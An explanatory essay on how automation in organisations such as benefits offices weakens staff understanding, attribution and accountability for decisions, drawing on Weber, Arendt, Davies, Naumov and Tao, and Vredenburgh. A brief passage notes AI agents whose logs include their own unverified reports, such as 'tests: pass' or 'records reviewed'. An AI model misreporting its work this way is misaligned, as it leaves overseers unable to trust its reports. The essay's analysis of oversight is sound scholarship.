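# Automated organisations: how people lose touch with the decisions they carry out, and why those decisions become hard to understand and attribute

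## What do "alienation" and "legibility" mean here?

An automated organisation is one where software handles steps in a decision that staff used to handle. Lenders use such software to decide who gets credit, public offices use it to decide who gets a benefit, and software companies use it to write and check code. It can be anything from a spreadsheet formula to an AI agent, which is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. At least some staff stay, and they still sign the letters, announce the results and defend them to anyone who complains.

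Critics of automated organisations claim that when software takes over steps in a decision, the organisation's members lose control of what the organisation does, stop understanding it, or stop regarding it as their own doing. As a result, they say, neither members nor outsiders can explain why the organisation decided as it did or say whose decision it was.

*Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), a work on law written as computer code, treats it as well known that bureaucracies alienate both their own staff and the people who deal with them, and suggests that computer systems may do so more intensely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this claim in an argument about AI risk. It argues that states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run them. Officials have discretion, the freedom to judge how a rule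 applies to a particular case, and others can question how they use it. In the possible future the paper describes, the decision processes of AI systems might be too complex for people to review, or people might be able to review them only with the help of more AI.

### One refusal, made in three ways

Take an invented case. A man with a damaged spine applies to a public office for a disability allowance, and the office refuses.

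When the office still used paper, a clerk reads the man's file. It holds a surgeon's letter from eight months ago, a recent physiotherapist's note saying he can walk 50 metres, and a form on which he has written that he can walk 200. The clerk goes by the form and signs the refusal. If he telephones, she can tell him that the 200 metres settled it. If he explains that he meant 200 metres with two rests, she or her supervisor can reopen the file. The supervisor also knows whom to speak to if the clerk was careless. The decision may still be a bad one, since she may have disliked his accent and used the 200 metres to justify the refusal afterwards. But he can ask the person who made the decision, and she could have decided otherwise.

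Ten years later the same clerk sits at a screen. Software has processed the file, and the screen shows a score of 38, a pass mark of 45 and a button to confirm the refusal. She may still open the file and overrule the score, but reading a file properly takes half an hour. She could read fourteen in a seven-hour day, and the system sends her ninety. That leaves less than five minutes for each, so she confirms the refusal. When the man telephones, she can give him the score and the pass mark, but these don't explain why he scored 38. If he complains, the complaint goes to her, because her name is still on the refusal.

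Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, supply a vocabulary for her position, although their own subject is programmers who approve code that AI agents have written. A person has authority over a decision if she holds the formal right to make it take effect and the organisation recognises her as the decision-maker, whether or not she understands it. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can reconstruct what went into the decision, what happened to it on the way and how it could be wrong, well enough to warrant responsibility for it. Her verification capacity is the number of decisions she can examine and understand in a given time, here fourteen a day. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when D has taken effect and nobody has both authority and capacity:

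Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Romanchuk and Bondar call the clerk's work at her screen "ritual review". She still signs, but her signature no longer depends on understanding. The office's records won't show the change, because an approval leaves the same entry whether she read for half an hour or only glanced. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, and they set "capacity" as a standard rather than measuring it. The argument also assumes that each decision needs its own approval and that nobody is responsible for the whole batch. Whoever in the benefits office chose the pass mark of 45 may understand very well how it affects a year's applicants while knowing nothing about this man.

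In the last version there is no clerk. Software collects the man's records, scores them, writes a letter and sends it overnight with the printed signature of the office's director. The letter's paragraph of reasons may describe how the score came about, or it may be stock text for low scores. The man cannot tell, and neither can the helpline employee, who sees the same paragraph. The engineers might be able to reconstruct the score, but they can't grant an allowance. An appeals officer could, if the office still has one. The director has never heard of the man, but she will have to answer for the letter if a tribunal summons her. The office still has control over these decisions, though. Whoever can move the pass mark from 45 to 37 can reverse his refusal and perhaps thousands of others in an afternoon, which no supervisor could have done when the office worked on paper.

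### Alienation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* defines alienation as "the problematic separation of a subject and object that belong together". The subject is usually a person; the object may be another person, an institution, nature or the person's own self. In an automated organisation, the object of interest is an act, such as the refusal. A person is alienated from an act when they take part in it but do not control it, understand it or regard it as their own.

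Many separations are harmless. The postman who delivers the refusal neither controls nor understands it, and nobody thinks this is a problem with his working life. A theory of alienation therefore needs a standard for what belongs together, and philosophers disagree about what that standard should be. An older tradition, best known through Marx, appeals to human nature. It holds that people realise themselves through productive work, so work that prevents this alienates them. Rahel Jaeggi tries to avoid relying on a fixed human nature. In her account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, alienation is people's failure to make their actions and projects their own. It can take the form of powerlessness, a role they cannot identify with, desires that feel foreign, or indifference to what they used to care about.

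A less demanding standard may be enough for officials. The office presents the clerk to the applicant as the person who decided, and the clerk's signature implies that the clerk could explain the decision. A postman doesn't sign the decision, so delivering it carries no such implication.

Alienation is different from disliking a job. A clerk may hate the pay and hours but still weigh every file and stand behind every refusal. Her successor, who works at a screen, may be happy in the job yet unable to say why the office has refused anyone. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of alienation. The successor's is objective, meaning that it depends on her situation, however she feels about it. Subjective alienation is the feeling of estrangement itself. A subjectively alienated clerk would lack what psychologists call a sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them,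 their effects. She would also lack psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, whoever legally owns it.

A person can be alienated from only part of a job. *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity* allows for this in its definition, where the disunity between a subject and an object always occurs in particular circumstances. A clerk might feel no connection with the refusals she confirms in the morning but a strong one with the home visits she makes in the afternoon.

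### Answering for a decision

The OECD's commentary on its AI principles, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, says that accountability, responsibility and liability are closely related but different, and that their meanings vary across languages. In this report, a person is responsible for an act if she deserves praise or blame for it. Accountability is a relationship, which Mark Bovens describes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as one between an actor, who must explain and justify what he did, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences. Liability means owing a legal remedy.

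Once software enters the office, liability, accountability and blame can fall on different parties. Suppose the refusal was wrong and the man has lost his home. The office may be liable for back payments, and the director is accountable because she must explain herself to the tribunal. Blame could lie with the clerk, the person who set the pass mark, the director who bought the system, or nobody. Attribution means tracing a decision to the person, office or body that made it, which does not settle who deserves blame. People can establish exactly who set the pass mark and still argue about whether that person did anything wrong.

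Several terms name ways this can fail. A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which it seems someone should be responsible, although nobody meets the conditions. A responsibility vacuum can exist even when a refusal is correct, if nobody both understood it and had the authority to approve it. Dan Davies uses "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands decisions to a rule or system, so that nobody can be made to answer for them. The helpline employee who can only repeat the letter works in one. Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The clerk with ninety files a day would become one if the office dismissed her for pressing the button.

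### Legibility, and who is reading whom

The political scientist James C. Scott made "legibility" a term of art for the state's view of society. *The Trouble with the View from Above*, his 2010 essay in Cato Unbound, gives the example of a road between two Connecticut towns. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work well for residents but not for an ambulance dispatcher, because several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so it is Route 77 on state maps. Permanent surnames and land registers helped tax collectors in a similar way. Scott worries that officials keep one feature of a place, discard the rest, and then act on what they have kept. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants then built houses with fewer of them, and their health suffered for generations.

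Scott mentions disability benefits among the purposes that require this sort of mapping, so the man with the damaged spine is an example of legibility in Scott's sense. His back becomes legible to the office as a form, a distance and a score of 38. But now that he has the letter, he is trying to understand the office's decision. Legibility in this reversed sense is how far people inside or outside an institution can tell what it decided, why, and through whom.

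A gain in Scott's kind of legibility can come with a loss in the reversed kind. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, argue that machine learning sorts people into much finer categories than paper bureaucracies could, while the humans who run the sorting "disappear behind an algorithmic curtain". *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, published on Schneier on Security, adds that when software both assembles the picture of the world and acts on it, the picture may not be legible even to the person in charge. The director of the benefits office would then understand her own institution about as poorly as the applicant does.

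Scott's worry also applies in reverse. An office can make itself easy to read by showing one convenient feature and leaving out the rest. Three numbered reasons in a refusal letter are easy to read whether or not they influenced the decision.

### Rules, models and agents

The type of software an office uses doesn't determine how much work is left to people. A forty-year-old program can send letters unaided, and an office can restrict the newest AI agent to drafting them for a clerk. The type of software still matters because it affects what is hidden.

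Fixed rules are instructions that people wrote, for instance to refuse anyone who can walk more than 150 metres. Anyone with the program and the man's data can rerun the case and get the same refusal for the same reason. But the program does not show how someone turned a phrase in a statute, perhaps "substantial difficulty in walking", into 150 metres. That person may have been a contractor whose name appears nowhere. Officials also lose discretion over cases that no drafter foresaw, a loss that scholars of public administration have studied at length.

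A statistical model contains rules that nobody wrote. Programmers supply past cases, and a training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs closely match the past outcomes. The applicant's score of 38 may combine hundreds of small influences, some with no obvious bearing on his back. Farrell and Fourcade give the example of using a phone's average battery level to predict whether its owner will repay a loan. They write that even specialists are often mystified by systems they have designed. A person can therefore see every weight and still have no reason to give the applicant. People still make choices, such as which past cases to use and where to set the pass mark, but the amount of arithmetic makes those choices easy to overlook.

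An AI agent's decision can be hard to understand largely because of the sequence of steps behind it. An agent settling the man's claim might search three databases, fail to open a fourth, summarise the surgeon's letter without its sentence about pain, and base the refusal on that summary. A log may record each step in plain English. Yet *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) argues that analysing a single decision is probably not enough to reveal the reasons for a long series of them, because those reasons lie in the overall plan. The log may also consist partly of the agent's own reports. Romanchuk and Bondar describe programs that accept the words "tests: pass" in an agent's output as evidence that the tests ran. The equivalent at the benefits office would be an entry reading "medical records reviewed" when no person or other program has confirmed the review.

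*Freedom at Work* connects alienation in AI-driven workplaces with missing explanations. It argues that technical opacity is not the largest threat to those explanations, and focuses instead on the isolation of workers. An office can leave its staff without explanations even when the program it uses is only ten lines long.

### What would count against the claim

If the clerk still weighs each case while software only fetches files and prints letters, the claim's starting premise is false. One could test this by showing clerks the same file with different scores. If their decisions do not change, the clerks are still deciding. Software also has not taken over a step that no person ever did. For example, a program that compares ten million bank transfers overnight has not replaced ten million human judgements.

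The claim that members lose control, knowledge or ownership would be weaker if clerks who no longer copied figures by hand spent the time with applicants, understood the rules better than before and overruled the software when it was wrong. It would also be weaker if clerks had little control to lose before the software arrived, for example because they already applied a points table under close supervision and had no say in the points. Questionnaires can settle only part of this, because workers who are content but can't explain why they refused an applicant are still objectively alienated from that decision.

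A good log would be the best evidence against the claim that automation makes decisions harder to explain or attribute. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011) argues that properly logged decision processes allow outside observers and auditors to monitor an organisation and to guarantee that only permissible arguments enter its choices. If a tribunal can establish from the log which data the system used, which version of the program ran and who set the pass mark, the automated refusal may be more legible than the clerk's, whose reasons were in her head. A fair comparison must also include the reasons the clerk thought of only after she had decided. Much of this argument depends on the decisions being logged properly.

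Staff could also be alienated and decisions illegible without one causing the other. A clerk who applies a published rule she thinks cruel may regard none of her refusals as her own, yet anyone can read the rule and trace it to the legislature that passed it. The small team that built a scoring model may control it completely and feel that it is theirs, while nobody, including the team, can explain why the man scored 38. If cases like these are common, something other than staff alienation makes decisions illegible, perhaps secrecy, the model's complexity, or an understaffed appeals desk.

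## How can an organisation do what none of its members decided?

Long before offices had computers, sociologists and philosophers described organisations that act without anyone quite deciding what to do. They disagree about whether the cause is how an office uses its staff, how it combines their opinions or how it deals with complaints.

### People as parts of an office

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of the modern office in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, two years after his death. An official holds a post with fixed powers, applies general rules, records what he does in files and reports to a superior. The post, the files and the budget belong to the office, so he leaves them behind when he goes. The outcome should depend as little as possible on who holds the post. An official does his job badly if he refuses a widow's pension because he dislikes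 her family or grants it because he pities her. Weber thought this impersonality was a major reason bureaucracy outperformed older kinds of administration.

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber argued that an official who thinks an order is wrong should say so, but that if his superior insists, his honour lies in carrying it out as though he agreed. Weber's bureaucracy is designed to separate officials from the decisions they carry out, but the political leader is still personally responsible for those decisions. The leader may not know much about them, however. Weber compared a minister facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts.

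The political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought a decision could have no owner at all. In *On Violence* (1970), she calls bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". Each bureau handles only one piece of a matter, so someone harmed by the result can go from office to office without finding anyone who decided it. She considered this the most tyrannical kind of rule, because there is nobody left who could even be asked to answer for it. But she did not accept it as an excuse. In a 1964 essay, she replied to people who said they had only been cogs in the Nazi state that a court tries a person, and can ask why he became a cog and remained one.

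Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took the comparison with machinery literally. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he wrote that anything used as an element in a machine is an element in it, even if it is flesh and blood. When an organisation uses a person for one narrow function, such as stamping a form, the rest of what she knows has no effect on the result. By this reasoning, the clerk who confirms refusals at her screen could have been a machine part in the paper office too, if her supervisor had only let her add up points.

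The American sociologist James Coleman explained why such an organisation can outlast everyone in it. In *The Asymmetric Society* (1982), he argues that modern corporations consist of positions, which people occupy for a while, and that the law treats the whole structure as a person able to own property and make contracts. Suppose a manager writes a rule in 1995 and retires in 2005. Her successors apply it because it comes with the job. By 2020 the organisation may be refusing people under a rule that none of its current staff chose and most have no power to repeal. Coleman's account also suggests why automation fits into organisations so easily. If a position is only a list of duties, software that performs them can fill it, and in principle software could fill nearly every position in a firm.

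### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave a related difficulty its usual name in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands*. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, so it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. For example, a minister might have asked the benefits office for savings, an analyst worked out how much several pass marks would save, a lawyer found the pass mark of 45 defensible, a committee approved it, and a manager set the clerks' daily targets. Each of them could truthfully say that the refusals also depended on other people's work.

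Thompson prefers to ask whether each person contributed to the outcome, and whether she did so knowingly and freely. He rejects blaming whoever is at the top, who may be a minister unaware of the pass mark. He also rejects blaming the whole group, which treats a lawyer who objected like an analyst who pressed for a higher number. Judging people separately weakens some excuses, such as "somebody else would have done it", because a person still contributed even if someone else would have done the same.

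Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, is less hopeful that an inquiry can settle who is to blame. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, he borrows the example of the space shuttle Challenger's loss in 1986 from a book by Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart. One explanation is that people at the contractor Morton Thiokol disregarded warnings about rubber seals in cold weather. Others are poor communication between the contractor and NASA, a NASA policy of launching unless someone could point to a specific danger, and a budget contest that made NASA anxious to keep its schedule. All of these can be true at once, so an investigator who wants to blame a particular party can choose the explanation that implicates that party. An investigator can still put Thompson's questions to people at every level, but somebody has to decide how far up to ask.

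### Reasons that belong to nobody

An organisation can also reach a decision that doesn't follow from its members' views, even when all of them are careful and honest. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, starting with a 2002 paper. They built on a puzzle legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

Suppose the man with the damaged spine appeals to a tribunal of three judges. The law grants the allowance if and only if he has substantial difficulty walking and the difficulty will last at least a year. The judges vote as follows.

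| | Substantial difficulty? | Will it last a year? | Grant the allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, their majority votes are not, because a majority accepts each condition for granting the allowance and a majority also votes to refuse it. If the tribunal votes only on the conclusion, it refuses the allowance but has trouble giving a reason in the letter, since only Judge B thinks that the difficulty will pass and only Judge C thinks that the man walks well enough. If the tribunal votes on each condition and lets the conclusion follow, it grants the allowance for reasons that only Judge A accepts in full.

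If there is a third condition, such as applying on time, the tribunal can grant the allowance even though every judge thinks the law requires a refusal. Suppose Judge A thinks the applicant fails only the third condition, Judge B only the second and Judge C only the first. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a tribunal that votes on each condition separately grants the allowance. The letter then gives three reasons for the decision, although no judge believes all three.

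If three judges settled the two original conditions by tossing coins, 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent, would produce this conflict. The rate among real judges could be higher or lower. List and Pettit proved that a voting rule will sometimes give inconsistent results if it accepts every combination of consistent opinions, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way. A group must give up one of these features to guarantee consistency. Pettit concludes that such a group can have a mind of its own, though philosophers dispute whether it can therefore be blamed.

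Offices often decide a case one requirement at a time without noticing. When a man applies for an allowance, one unit checks how far he can walk, another checks how long his condition will last, and the office pays him once both units confirm that he meets their requirement. Nobody has to consider whether he should get the allowance. In a paper office, the person who assembled the file might have considered it anyway, but software that assembles the file includes this check only if someone has programmed it to.

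The dilemma makes it harder to explain a group's decision, but people may still be able to tell who made it. The table above shows how each judge voted and which procedure produced the result, and readers can reconstruct it if the judges publish separate opinions. They can also ask who chose the procedure, because that person in effect chose whether to grant the allowance.

### When must someone have been able to stop it?

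Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, ask which procedures guarantee that at least one individual is responsible for the outcome, whatever it is. They represent a procedure as a tree. At each branching point, the participants act simultaneously, and their combined actions determine which branch they follow. Every path ends in Yes or No.

A participant is responsible for a Yes if, at some point on the path to it, they could have forced a No whatever the others did. Likewise, a participant is responsible for a No if they could have forced a Yes. A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no participant is responsible.

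Naumov and Tao's first example is the launch of American nuclear missiles. The President must authorise a launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If the President authorises a launch and an officer does not turn his key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch. Neither officer could have forced a launch, because the other could always have refused. Letting any one of the three stop a launch makes launches easy to prevent, but it also means that nobody is responsible whenever no launch happens.

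A dean may decide a matter herself or send it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can force either result, but the dean could have forced both, so she is responsible even when the committee decides. Naumov and Tao call a participant a "dictator" at a point where he can force whichever result he chooses, Yes or No. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every path from start to finish passes through a point where somebody is a dictator. The dictator can differ from path to path, and no election need take place. They prove that, when everyone can see all earlier moves, a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

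One half holds because a dictator could have forced the opposite of whatever happened, so he is always responsible. The other half concerns a path on which nobody is ever a dictator. If anyone is responsible at its end, the path has a first point where someone, say Ann, can force one of the outcomes, say Yes. Nobody else can force a No there, since both outcomes cannot happen, and Ann can't either, or she would be a dictator. If Ann then acts to secure a Yes, the others can act so that she never gains the power to force a No. The procedure then ends in a Yes that nobody could have prevented alone, which is a gap.

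The theorem depends heavily on what "responsible" means. Naumov and Tao draw on the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. It comes from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to argue that it is false. They also take "could have done otherwise" to mean that a person could have guaranteed a different outcome alone. If all ten members of a firing squad shoot accurately, none of them could have saved the prisoner by holding fire, so by this definition none of them is responsible for his death. Few people would accept that conclusion. Thompson would reject it because each member contributed knowingly.

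The result also holds only for yes-or-no decisions. With a third option, a participant may be able to block each outcome without being able to force any, so a procedure can avoid gaps without a dictator. When participants cannot see everything that has happened, Naumov and Tao count a person as responsible only if he knew how to prevent the outcome. Someone who draws the short straw is not responsible, because although he could have drawn the long one, he didn't know which it was. Under this definition, gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships no longer match exactly.

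Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, caution that the earlier results apply only to the kinds of procedure those results cover. Jiang and Naumov look for someone responsible only when something goes wrong, which is often all that people want. Suppose two factories can pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. Either factory can save the fish by not polluting, so if the fish die, both are responsible, although neither was a dictator. Each may then blame the other, a problem they call diffusion of responsibility.

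Vetoes don't help when the harm comes from failing to act. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support him. If neither supports an innocent prisoner, neither could have saved him alone. The same problem arises in a benefits office when two officials wrongly refuse an allowance that both must approve. The office could solve it by letting either official grant the allowance, but it would then make more mistaken payments. It could also give one official the final say, but the theorem does not require that official to have read the file.

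### Accountability sinks

Whether a decision falls into an accountability sink depends more on the power to change it than on how the organisation reached it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability: people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This resembles Naumov and Tao's definition, although Davies allows for degrees. The page gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff to improve its accounts. A guest arrives and his room isn't ready. The desk clerk can offer him a voucher but can't hire a cleaner, and the guest can't reach the executive who made the cut.

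According to Davies, a sink can work only if it stops the reactions of the people affected by a decision from changing how the system operates. The hotel guest may complain, and the clerk may sympathise, but next month's cleaning budget stays the same. New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024) retells a grimmer example from Davies's book. In 1999 the Dutch airline KLM found that 440 pet squirrels had arrived without the right paperwork, and airport staff put them into an industrial shredder. KLM expressed "sincere regret" after a public outcry, but by then the complaints could affect only the airline's reputation.

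Davies owes his explanation of sinks largely to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to organisations from the 1950s onwards. In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies says its basic law is that a control system needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls. No director can know everything about ninety files per clerk per day, so she has to reduce the information she receives. She reads averages and treats each department as a black box, looking at what goes in and comes out but not at what happens inside. Davies's example is a treasury secretary who orders a bond sale without knowing how the traders work, while the traders don't know how banks settle the trades. Everyone simplifies in this way, and no large organisation could run otherwise. It becomes a problem when managers discard the complaints that they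 needed to see to know something was wrong.

Beer went further and regarded organisations themselves as artificial intelligences. Davies (2024), in *The Unaccountability Machine*, adopts the idea and writes that a corporation or government department can take decisions "completely distinct from the intentions of any of the people who compose it". The discursive dilemma shows that this is possible in a precise sense, but not that it is common, and the people responsible in Davies's cases are sometimes easier to identify than his phrase suggests. In one case, as A Working Library reports it, Fox News broadcast false claims about Dominion's voting machines when nobody seems to have explicitly decided to lie and everyone understood that audience figures came first. But Dominion sued, and court filings revealed private messages in which named presenters and executives doubted the claims, so much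 of what had looked like nobody's decision could be traced to individuals.

Davies set out to write a book about how terrible accountability sinks are, but he told Salon that "an attack of intellectual honesty" then set him back about a year. He had realised that a modern economy is too complicated for individuals to take every decision personally and answer for it. Consistency matters too. People want a judge to follow the written law even when she would prefer another result, because otherwise they would be at the mercy of her prejudices. This argument resembles Weber's. In a later post, Davies adds that managers build some sinks to protect themselves, while others arise because an organisation makes so many decisions.

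The concession shows that the term is loosely defined. In the interview, Davies defines a sink as a mechanism that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. A judge bound by a statute loosely fits that definition, since she can say that the law decided. In his book, a sink must also cut off feedback, which a court that hears appeals doesn't do. The narrower definition is more useful because it distinguishes the benefits office with an appeals officer from the one with only a helpline. It also fits Davies's remedy of restoring the broken link from the people at the bottom to those who decide. He says less about how to do this, and a review in Project Syndicate praises his diagnosis but complains that he offers few answers.

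### What computers added

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computers were eroding accountability, and she named four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the same four barriers to machine learning.

The first is Thompson's problem of many hands. Thompson wrote about officials, who mostly worked for one government and had superiors who could question them. Software brings in people outside the organisation. A supplier's programmers write part of a program and take another part from a public library, whose authors have never heard of the benefits office. The program depends on other programs and on hardware, and a fault may lie in any of them or in how they fit together. With machine learning, a developer may also start from a model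 that strangers trained for general use. If the model then works badly on disability claims, its maker can blame the developer for misusing it, and the developer can blame the maker for not stating its limits. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is the "bug". People blame a clerk who misreads a date, but when a program misreads ten thousand dates, its makers may call it a bug and say that all software has bugs, as if no one could have prevented it. Better testing tools can make it negligent to miss a bug that was once considered unavoidable. Machine learning, however, makes it easier to present errors as unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. It gets about 60 of every 1,000 scans wrong, and its makers can describe each error as expected, even though people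 decided that 94 per cent was good enough.

The third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Officials could always blame a rule or a superior, but a computer is more tempting to blame because it does work that a responsible person used to do. Blaming it can end an inquiry early, since people who have found one cause tend to stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet caused the death, but it had no intentions. A computer has none either, so there is no use in asking it why it stayed, as Arendt asked the cog.

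The fourth barrier, ownership without liability, comes from law and business more than from computing. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their programs but used licences to disclaim responsibility for what the programs did. Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern among firms that sell machine learning systems and refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. Weber's office owned its files, but a benefits office that rents its scoring software may not be allowed to see how the software works.

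Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to how companies produce and sell software and how institutions adopt it, not to software itself. They give an example of people weakening two of the barriers. When researchers found that machine learning systems discriminated unfairly, many treated this as something developers were obliged to correct, rather than calling it a bug or blaming the mathematics, and designed training methods to reduce it.

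## Why does it matter whether people understand the organisation they act for?

A man who has lost his disability allowance needs an explanation so that he can appeal. It is less clear why the clerk who confirmed the decision would need one. The office pays her whether or not she understands its scoring system, and if the scores are accurate, her understanding might not change any result. Philosophers who think she still loses something by not understanding it draw mainly on Marx and Hegel.

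### Marx and Hegel on alienation

Marx argues in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* that wage labour separates workers from their own activity, from the product, which belongs to somebody else, from their "species-being", and from other people. By "species-being" Marx means the human capacity for free and conscious activity, which workers now use only to stay alive.

Of the kinds of separation Marx describes, the worker's separation from his own activity matters most for automated organisations. Marx thinks it explains the worker's separation from his product, which could hardly seem alien to him if he had not already become estranged from himself while making it. He works because he has to and feels at home only when he stops. His activity belongs to someone else, who Marx insists is a human being, not a god or a force of nature. This is hard to reconcile with Arendt's "rule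 by Nobody". Understanding also matters fairly little in Marx's account, since a mill hand who understood the mill's finances completely would still be working for its owner.

Hegel, who wrote a generation before Marx, thought understanding mattered more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed that the family, the economy and the state of his time already allowed people to realise themselves, so people were not objectively alienated. But many failed to see this and felt estranged from these institutions, which is subjective alienation. Marx thought people in capitalist society were alienated in both ways. He therefore wanted to overturn its institutions, while Hegel thought people needed to change their attitude to them.

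In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adopts Hegel's distinction but not his favourable view of modern society. She calls people subjectively alienated when something systematically prevents them from understanding whether their institutions are good or bad, and why. The term covers more than a feeling of estrangement. A clerk who enjoys her job but cannot find out whether her office treats applicants fairly is also subjectively alienated.

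### A just society that nobody understands

Vredenburgh asks readers to imagine living in an unjust society with a trustworthy, all-knowing oracle. The oracle tells them that their society will become just within five years. Five years later, a central algorithmic system allocates benefits and burdens and administers the laws. The citizens know from the oracle that their society is just, but the system is too complex for anyone except the oracle to understand, so no citizen knows why.

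People usually want automated decisions explained so that they can contest them and expose unfairness. Those reasons don't apply in this society, because it has no unfairness to expose. Vredenburgh expects many readers to feel that it still lacks something, and she tries to identify what. If they are right, explanations must have some further value.

Vredenburgh starts with what she calls a practical orientation, the attitude a person takes towards the institutions that shape their life. They may endorse an institution, oppose it or be indifferent to it, and this affects what they do. Someone who rejects an institution may protest or leave, while someone indifferent may go along with it. The attitude may or may not fit the institution. A teacher has reason to endorse a school system that gives children equal opportunities and reason to oppose one that preserves unjust class differences. Vredenburgh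 thinks it is better to have a fitting attitude than a comfortable but mistaken one, just as it is better to find out that a supposed friend is only using you.

The oracle has already given the citizens a true belief, so she has to show why that isn't enough. One reason is that people's practical orientation should be their own considered stance, so it must rest on reasons they can state, not on luck or habit. It also has to guide them in situations nobody has told them about. Very little follows from the single fact that the schools are just, but someone who understands what makes them just can work out which changes would make them worse.

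According to Vredenburgh, understanding institutions such as schools means grasping a correct explanation of how they work and why that makes them good or bad. The explanation is therefore part of having a considered stance on them, rather than a tool for acquiring one, which is why she says it has value beyond its uses. She requires only that institutions make these explanations available, because requiring everyone to learn how every institution works would demand too much and leave people less time for the rest of their lives.

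Her other argument is that no job description covers every situation, so whoever holds the job must fill the gaps with their own judgement of what it is for. *Alienation and the AI-Driven Workplace*, Vredenburgh's 2021 conference poster, gives the example of someone asking how to be a good teacher in an oppressive society, which a list of duties can't answer. *Freedom at Work* mentions a school district that tried to improve attendance by failing pupils who were late more than nine times in a term. The rule hurt poorer pupils, who relied on buses that were often late. A teacher who knows only the rule can record the tenth lateness, but one who also knows what the rule is for and whom it hurts can warn a pupil in time or ask the district to change it.

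The clerk in the paper office had gaps of this kind to fill. If she knew what the allowance was for, she would have a reason to ask whether the man could walk his 200 metres without resting. When she works at a screen, the software fills most of those gaps for her. The argument from roles gets weaker as a role gets narrower, and a critic could say that she no longer needs to understand the office because her job doesn't require it. She still has to decide what to tell the man on the telephone and whether to go on working there.

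This argument can also make explanations seem valuable only because they help people get good results. The teacher's pupils might do just as well if a voice in her ear told her the right thing to do at every moment. Vredenburgh therefore has to hold that acting on one's own understanding is part of doing the job well, and not everybody will agree.

### Isolation and control

Vredenburgh thinks technical opacity, the difficulty even experts have in explaining a complex model's outputs, has received too much attention. Workers mostly need explanations of what a system is for and what it does to people. If nobody should stay in jail for lack of money, a court employee can tell that a bail algorithm is wrong without knowing how it calculated a particular bail amount.

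Workers sometimes need to know the rules that connect a system's inputs to its outputs, but they can often know these without reading the code. When Indiana automated its welfare system, the software treated any mistake in an applicant's paperwork as a "failure to cooperate", and people lost their benefits within a month. Denied applications doubled in three years to more than a million. Vredenburgh thinks knowing this one rule helps reveal that the system was policing and punishing poor people.

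Indiana is a favourable example because somebody had written the rule down. With a statistical model, there may be nobody who can state the rule connecting inputs to outputs. The clerk may know what the allowance is for and still be unable to tell whether a score of 38 serves that purpose. Technical opacity may therefore matter more in her office than Vredenburgh's ranking suggests.

Vredenburgh considers isolation a greater threat. She takes an example from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's book *Ghost Work* (2019). An Uber driver, Sam, shaves off his beard, and software finds that his selfie no longer matches the photograph on file. The two pictures go to Ayesha, a freelancer in Hyderabad, who earns a small payment for judging whether both show Sam. Such platforms divide work into tasks so small that workers may not know what they are contributing to. Someone labelling pictures may not know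 that the pictures will go into a database, or what the database is for, and cannot see whether too many of them come from one part of the world. Most of these workers have no colleagues nearby, and the platforms generally give them no way to talk to each other or to a manager.

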